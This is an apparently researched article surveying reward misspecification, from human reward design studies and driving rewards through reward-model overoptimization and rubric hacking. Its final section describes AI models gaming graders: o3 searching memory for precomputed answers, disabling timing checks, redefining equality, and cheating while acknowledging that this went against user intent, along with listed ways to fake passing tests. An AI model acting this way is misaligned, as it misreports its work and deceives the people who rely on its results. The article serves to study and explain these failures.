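The learning rate gives the clearest evidence here because it only controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates. The discount factor, by contrast, can change which policy is best, so a reward might reasonably do well with one value and badly with another. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each score was an average of only ten runs, but the largest differences remained when Booth and colleagues repeated those cases 1,000 times.

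Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Training takes longer with deep neural networks, so this test used 107 reward functions that people wrote in the second study. Across six pairs of algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents were free of hunger for about 28 steps per episode under one algorithm and 3 under another. For the two algorithms that agreed most, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain [0, 0, 1, 1].

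Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. It is a problem for research as well as design, because if a team tunes a reward using its own algorithm and then compares that algorithm with another on the same reward, the other algorithm is at a disadvantage.

### What 30 trained people wrote

The 30 participants in the second study were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and explained their reasoning as they worked. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid. Food and water moved to new corners whenever a participant trained a new agent, and the reward had to work for every layout.

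Booth and colleagues judged each reward separately from the algorithm by calculating the best policy for that reward and checking whether it avoided hunger as well as the best policy for the true objective did. Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed this test in at least one layout. Eleven of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed only when they were further apart. The other five failed even in the easier layouts.

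Inverse reward design assumes rewards like those eleven, which are reliable only in some situations. Participant P23, for example, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. The best policy under this reward is the right one when the food is nearby, but when the food is in the opposite corner, the agent earns more by staying hungry and collecting 0.5 per step for not being thirsty than by travelling to the food.

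All but one of the participants (97%) added some form of shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the true objective. Anyone who wrote [0, 0, 1, 1] would have passed the test, so the study is poor evidence that this goal was hard to express. It does show that trained people, given a goal they could have written down directly, usually wrote something else, and that more than half of them changed the task by doing so. A $10 bonus for the ten agents with the best cumulative performance may have encouraged this, because that measure favours fast learning.

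Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one algorithm. Participant P20, for instance, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

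This is weaker evidence than the count of invalid rewards. A reward counted as overfitted if an earlier one beat it by 20,000, which is only 4 steps per episode, with just one of the three algorithms. The test also ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen, so a reward that suited that algorithm perfectly could still count as overfitted.

### Why the best policy was to drink forever

Recordings of people thinking aloud help explain the invalid rewards. P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and should earn 1, while being both was worst and should earn −1. For the two states in between, P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward function was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0].

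This is a sensible ranking of states, because an agent that isn't thirsty can soon eat. But the agent adds up reward over time. If it stands at the water and drinks at every step, it is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Suppose it goes to eat instead, the food is 9 steps away, the longest distance in the small grid, and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step, so the agent can then eat for 10 steps on average, and the last of these leaves it thirsty.

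| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk to the food (hungry) | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| eat (neither hungry nor thirsty) | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| eat once more, and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| walk back (hungry and thirsty) | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| drink (hungry) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

The trip earns 2.65 in 29 steps, or about 0.09 per step, which is less than a third of what the agent gets by staying at the water. Trips on which it gets thirsty before reaching the food are worse still, and including them brings the average down to about −0.08. An agent that maximises this reward therefore drinks forever and scores 0 on the true objective. (With the food only 3 steps away, the same calculation gives eating about 0.32 per step, so the two policies are nearly level.)

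P25 mistakenly rewarded states for what they might lead to. A learning algorithm already works out how promising each state is from the rewards that follow it, so a designer who also rewards promise counts it twice. If P25 had used the same four numbers as potentials and added the resulting shaping rewards to the true objective, the best policy would have stayed the same, by the shaping theorem.

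Most participants (83%) scored the states this way at some point, by asking how good each one was to be in. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of invalid rewards. One participant, P23, explained during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward with that feature.

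How far these results extend to professional work is uncertain. The study covered one toy task, most participants were students, and they had only an hour. An engineer with a week would probably notice an agent that never left the water. On the other hand, participants had to set only four numbers and already knew how the agent would be scored. Booth and colleagues point out that in many real tasks, working out what counts as success is itself hard.

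### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions, which researchers had written with more time and for a harder task. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 in detail, usually by writing to the researchers. They compiled eight checks that designers can apply to any reward function. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, but the other four only give warnings.

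| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | It rewards a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail gave a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | It ranks two drives in the opposite order to people | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | It accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
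| 4. Loopholes | The trained agent does something undesirable that the reward encourages | no catastrophic cases |
| 5. Missing outcomes | It leaves out something that matters, such as the passengers' experience | no count |
| 6. Double counting | Two parts measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | no count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer tuned it to improve the agent's performance | 8 of 8 who described their process |
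| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step or the conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 |

The shaping rewards included bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane, for not changing lanes and for steering straight at all times. These are usually good habits, but a bonus for not changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

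A simple example shows why so many rewards failed the second check. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a crash. If it crashes halfway, its return is 5 − 3 = 2. A parked car gets 0, so the reward function ranks crashing above staying parked. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the return for the crash to −95, and the reward then passes the second check.

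The third check measures how much risk the reward still allows. Driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the car's probability *p* of completing the trip satisfies 10*p* − 95(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. Including the 5 kilometres driven before the crash, the car covers 100 kilometres per crash.

This matches the penalty because a car that earns 1 point per kilometre and loses *C* points per crash gains from driving as long as it crashes less than once every *C* kilometres. A designer who would accept no more than one crash in 500,000 kilometres needs a penalty of 500,000. A penalty of 100 looks severe beside a reward of 1, and the problem shows only when someone adds up the rewards for a whole drive. Students working on the grid and researchers working on cars seem to have made the same kind of mistake by judging the numbers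 one step at a time.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer can use it to tune a shaping reward that she keeps separate from the true one, or to revise the reward when watching an agent teaches her something about her own goal. The second case would include the people in the office who had never thought about how much a spill matters. But if a designer changes the reward only because the agent learns better that way, she may be changing the task without noticing.

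These were research prototypes, and the papers are now at least five years old. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that reward functions for driving often have inadequately defined parts, do not account for the driving context and do not combine objectives well.

### Weighing one outcome against another

Combining objectives is difficult partly because they are measured in different units. A driving reward is usually a weighted sum of measures such as progress, safety, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Even breaking the law can have consequences in several units, such as money, time in court or time in prison. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers set the weights by trial and error because they have no principled way to compare such outcomes.

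Even a single measure can involve an implicit choice of weights. Suppose designers reward a taxi's progress in the obvious way, by the fraction of the route it covers. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Passengers would much prefer the second, since a cancelled trip at least leaves them where they started. A better measure would have to account for what being dropped at each point is worth to a passenger, which depends on whether she is going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

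One proposal is to convert everything into money. Governments already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a route that adds a one-in-a-million chance of death would have to save more than $11.60 in time and fuel to be worth taking. That figure gives the designer a weight she didn't invent. She still has to put a price on everything else and decide whether the reward should cover pedestrians and nearby residents as well as passengers.

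Others start by ranking the objectives. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) arranges driving objectives in levels, with avoiding collisions, staying in the permitted area and reaching the destination at the top. It puts all the objectives on a common scale and gives larger weights to the higher levels. People may find it easier to agree on a ranking than on a set of numbers. However, ranking safety above comfort is consistent with weighting it 2 to 1 or 2,000 to 1, so the ratio depends on the rule that turns levels into weights.

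### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Knox and colleagues' second check compares a reward function with a person's preferences between drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

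$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The designer can calculate the score without training an agent or knowing the true reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score if the trajectories in each pair start the same way.

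In their example, the return is 10 for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky drive that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The score can look respectable at 0.67 even though the one disagreement is over whether to send out a car that crashes on every tenth trip. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so it doesn't measure how serious a disagreement is. It also covers only the trajectories that someone has ranked, and an agent that maximises the reward may find behaviour unlike any of them.

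Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and tried to pick the reward function in each pair that better matched the expert's preferences.

| Help given | Picked the reward that trained better agents | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| with the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
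| with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants made better choices and found the work easier when they had the score, and 55% of them did no better than chance without it. But they only had to choose between existing rewards, and the "expert" ranking came from the true objective, which a designer doesn't normally have. In practice, somebody would have to watch the trajectories and rank them, and the study didn't count the time this takes.

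In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged pairs of video clips by eye. All the participants could see the return that their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

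The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The group of five had a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that tuning by hand was too laborious even with help, and then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly.

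### Finding the weights by asking questions

Shi and Knox propose replacing the tuning with a fixed procedure. The designer first lists her objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so time becomes the fundamental objective. She then picks a measure for each fundamental objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds.

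This can produce more measures than she needs, so the second step removes redundant ones. If several measures depend on a common cause, measuring the cause may be enough. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest set of measures that covers all the others, given a diagram of what affects what and the cost of each measurement. This step deals with double counting, the sixth of the driving checks, but it requires somebody to know the causes.

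The third step sets the weights by asking a person to choose between imaginary outcomes. Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 point for each step it takes, and the designer knows only that the penalty for a spill is between 0 and 100 points. She could ask the person at the desk whether one spill would be worse than 50 extra steps. If the answer is yes, the penalty is above 50, and she next asks about 75 extra steps. Each answer halves the range, so seven answers reduce it to less than 1 point.

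The method works in the same way with several weights. Suppose trip A is 10 minutes shorter than trip B but scores 1 point lower on passenger satisfaction. If someone prefers A, then

$$10\,w_{\text{time}} \ge w_{\text{satisfaction}}$$

where each $w$ is the weight on that measure. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the inequality rules out all the points on one side of a flat boundary. The algorithm finds the centre of the region that remains and makes up a pair of trips whose boundary passes through it, so either answer removes roughly half. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and only slowly with the precision required.

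The procedure is efficient because it skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones, but this also makes it fragile. Suppose the true penalty for a spill is 60, but the person mistakenly answers the first question by saying she would rather have the spill than 50 extra steps. All later questions concern penalties below 50. Even if she answers them perfectly, the procedure produces a penalty just under 50, and nothing in her answers reveals the mistake. A conflict between answers is often the only sign that someone has made an error, yet Shi and Knox present it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict.

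The procedure also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, so 50 extra steps are exactly 50 times as bad as one. A person waiting for coffee might not notice five extra steps but might mind 50 a great deal, because the coffee would be cold. A designer who thought of this could measure the coffee's temperature instead.

Shi and Knox report no experiment, but *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests a similar method in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. Language models choose what to measure, and the method weights these measures to fit preferences between imaginary outcomes. Each pair of outcomes differs in at most two respects, to make the choice easier.

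In one version, a language model read a description of the goal and answered the questions. The researchers compared the reward fitted to its answers with one that a model had written directly from the same description. They scored both by their alignment coefficient with the true reward. For one of the insulin goals, the fitted reward scored 0.84 and the directly written reward only 0.21, even though the description was more detailed than a real designer could probably provide. For an easy traffic goal, both scores were nearly perfect, and for a harder one, both were about 0.2.

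The large gap on the insulin goal suggests that answering many small questions can work better than writing the whole formula at once, even when the same information is available. But no people took part, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people can give meaningful answers about imaginary outcomes, some of which are physically impossible.

Questions like these can set the weight on a measure only if the measure exists. Shi and Knox assume that someone can measure passenger satisfaction as a single number. Knox and colleagues had considered averaging the ratings passengers give after a ride, but worried that such reports are biased and that constant surveys would be a nuisance. They suggested recording whether passengers use the service again, which is easier to observe, but a passenger may come back because the service is cheap or because there is no other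 way to get home.

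## Experiments in which the true objective is known

A taxi company that rewards its cars for repeat customers can't tell how much passenger satisfaction it is losing, because it has no measure of satisfaction. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which they can calculate both the true objective and a proxy for it. They define a true score, train the agent only on the proxy reward, and record both during training. If the proxy reward rises while the true score falls, they can see when the two began to diverge and by how much.

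### A boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which arose by accident. An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

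The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing each lap so that it hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which is also what went wrong with the bicycle that rode in circles. The layout of the course mattered as much as the reward. If there had been no lagoon, or if the targets had not reappeared, the boat might have learned to race under the same scoring rule.

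### Anecdotes and how often they happen

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people working on them. For 16 of these, the researchers involved gave new first-hand accounts.

Two cases come from simulated battles in the game StarCraft II. The designers gave a team of agents an extra reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemies. In experiments without this extra reward, the agents ran out of the area in which the simulator let them control their units, and the game's built-in program took over and fought competently for them. Correcting the reward would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the simulator.

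In another case, people watched video clips of a robot claw and chose the clip in which the claw came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to move the claw in front of the object from the camera's point of view, which looked like a grasp on video but wasn't one. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

The cases collected by Dharna and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. They chose the cases for being surprising, and nobody counted the agents that learned their tasks normally. The collection also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed, so the true rate could be higher or lower than it suggests. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to fix a set of reward functions in advance and report what happened with each one.

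### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did this on a small scale. They used four simulations: motorway traffic with a few automated cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each one they defined a true reward, and they wrote nine flawed proxies in all. The proxies had three kinds of error:

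- **Wrong weights:** the proxy measures the right things but gives one too little weight.
- **Wrong measures:** the proxy uses different measures for the same aim, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures only part of the system, such as speed near one junction.

They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

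| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | Fell through a sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong measures | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic example, agents' behaviour changed suddenly with network size. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge an automated car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars drive at 25 metres per second and slow to 20 when a twentieth joins them. The average speed of all 20 cars is 20 metres per second if the last car joins and 23.75 if it never moves. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the slip road, even though its passengers never finish their commute.

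This was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which would happen half the time by chance. Every detector they reported did this less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks.

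The experiments also made agents more capable by training them for longer, giving them finer control of a car and testing more of the population for infection. Like larger networks, each of these changes could lower the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. With this proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward but long enough training did, so the table understates how many of the nine proxies could fail.

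In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation, even under the policies that exploited the difference between them, so a simple check of the proxies would not have revealed the danger either.

The five failures out of nine don't show how often real reward functions fail, because the researchers made these proxies flawed on purpose. They also chose which objectives counted as true. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the "true" objective was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' extra insulin cost more than it saved. A patient with good insurance would probably consider the same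 result a success.

### A reward model in place of people

For a language model, the true objective is usually what people want from an answer. This is expensive to measure, so developers often optimise against a reward model instead. To see where this goes wrong, they would have to keep asking people to judge the answers during optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

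They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the distance from the original model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score $R$ followed these two curves:

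$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ represents the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it, though their values differ between the two methods. The score starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores.

The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. This happens at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, with a gold score of 0.8. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

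| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (*d*) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these numbers, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is hardly better on the true objective than the one with the highest proxy score out of four. The proxy score doesn't show this, because choosing from more answers can only raise it.

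Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to 60,000. This makes the formula much more convincing than one that only fits the data used to choose it. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-*n* did for the same improvement. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of distance, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

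Larger reward models lowered $\beta$. In the example, halving $\beta$ to 0.1 would double the peak score to 1.6 and move the peak to $d = 4$. Best-of-*n* would need about 24 million answers to reach that peak, so in practice it would not over-optimise.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training once on 8,000 different ones did.

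The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents do more damage. Perhaps the larger traffic networks found a strategy that the smaller ones couldn't carry out, while both language models could already produce the kinds of answer that the proxy overrated. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so the question remains open.

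### How much optimisation the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as a stand-in for the true objective.

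Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the average gain in true quality satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$.

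If $p = 1$, the limit is about $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This held even when they added noise that changed a third of the gold model's choices. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the rule on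 human preferences or on a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that score against a written rubric

A single score from a reward model does not show the reasons for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any such score compresses a complicated objective, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same number. Developers who want more detail can use a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics are now common for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

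A rubric can fail because the judge applies it wrongly or because the rubric itself is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They trained a language model using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected. For medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

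A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

The strong judge didn't solve the second problem. The three reference models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1 point more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, which are easier to list than everything it should avoid.

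In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. On a difficult set of medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without this change.

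Adding up the criteria can also give a high score to an answer that omits the most important advice. Suppose a rubric about a baby's fever has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is to tell the parents to seek urgent care. An answer that meets only the other nine scores 0.9, while one that gives only the urgent advice scores 0.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested for this problem by editing a model's medical answers before any training. Naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

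After training, the model's score on rubrics of the kind it trained on had risen from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria that doctors had written and the researchers had kept out of training had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became four times as long, but length wasn't the main cause of the fall, since cutting them by 42% left the second score unchanged. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only by meeting a whole group, recovered about a third of the loss. Adding up credit for separate criteria is therefore part of the explanation, and the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues found may account for some of the rest.

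Rubric training doesn't always do harm. On creative and other writing tasks, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every comparison.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a rubric's accuracy matters mainly in distinguishing among the best answers, since optimisation concentrates there. *CARE* (2026) adds that the best answers change during training, so a rubric that was accurate at the start can become exploitable. CARE therefore revises the criteria as training continues.

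### Choosing what counts as the truth

All these measurements depend on the score that the researchers treat as true. When Gao and colleagues' language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a long description of a pothole, which is the better answer by the experiment's definition because its gold score was 0.55.

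The choice of judge can reverse a result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two AI judges compare a model's answers to science questions from before and after training, without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, so the medical result is more secure.

Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve without making it turn downwards. This is a good reason to trust the curves' shape more than their height. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out errors that grow as the model's answers change. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random error, and notes that the true reward can't be observed in practice.

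When the true score is a formula, as in Pan and colleagues' simulations, researchers can measure exactly how far the reward diverges from it. These are also the tasks in which reward design is easiest, because a designer who had the formula could train on it. Cost is sometimes an obstacle, as Yang and colleagues' stronger judge was 20 times as expensive as the one they used for training. The experiments are good evidence that better maximising can make a flawed reward more harmful. They provide much less evidence about how flawed a reward is likely to be when nobody can write down the true objective, since the researchers either created the flaw themselves or measured it against another model.

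Gao and colleagues similarly note that they measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model's choices, but not the gap between people's choices and what they really want. Their example of the second gap is a robot claw that only seemed to grasp an object. A reward model that predicted the judges' choices perfectly would have learned the judges' mistake.

A developer without a gold score also has to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view and measure how much less probable the same answers are under the model without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the reference models' score peaked. They needed the reference models' scores to confirm this.

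## Observation of language models trained on automatic tests

For some tasks, a program can check a language model's answer, so developers do not need a rubric or a judge. The program can run the model's code on a set of tests, or compare its final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. The result becomes the reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the checking program is called the grader.

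### How wrong code can pass

A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, but a set of tests covers only the cases on its list. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the grader runs three tests:

| Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 5 |
| 1, 9 | 9 |
| 3, 4 | 4 |

A function that always returns the second number passes all three tests, so it earns the same reward as a correct one, though it fails whenever the first number is larger. Another test, for example with the inputs 7 and 2, would catch it. But a model that can run commands can also earn the reward in ways that no list of inputs rules out. It might edit the tests, find the file with the answers, or end the program early with the signal that means "success".

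If a model solves a hard problem honestly in 1% of its attempts and cheats successfully in 5%, training reinforces cheating five times as often. The US standards agency NIST notes that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions. In effect, the reward function includes everything that can change the grader's result, such as the files the model can reach.

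### Cheating that the model could recognise

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how models behaved when METR, an independent evaluator, gave them difficult programming and AI research tasks. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the step the grader needed to time it properly. In another, o3 changed the meaning of "equals" so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer came out true.

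The rate of cheating depended heavily on the tasks. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The rates may differ because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software that connected the model to them was different.

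These rates could be too low. The evaluators looked for suspicious runs by checking for implausibly high scores and by asking another model to read the transcripts. When they used both methods on the same runs of an earlier model, they found five cases of cheating, but both methods caught only two of them.

Ignorance of the designers' intent explains why the CoastRunners boat circled a lagoon, since it had no concept of a race, but it doesn't explain o3's cheating. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. Even when the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

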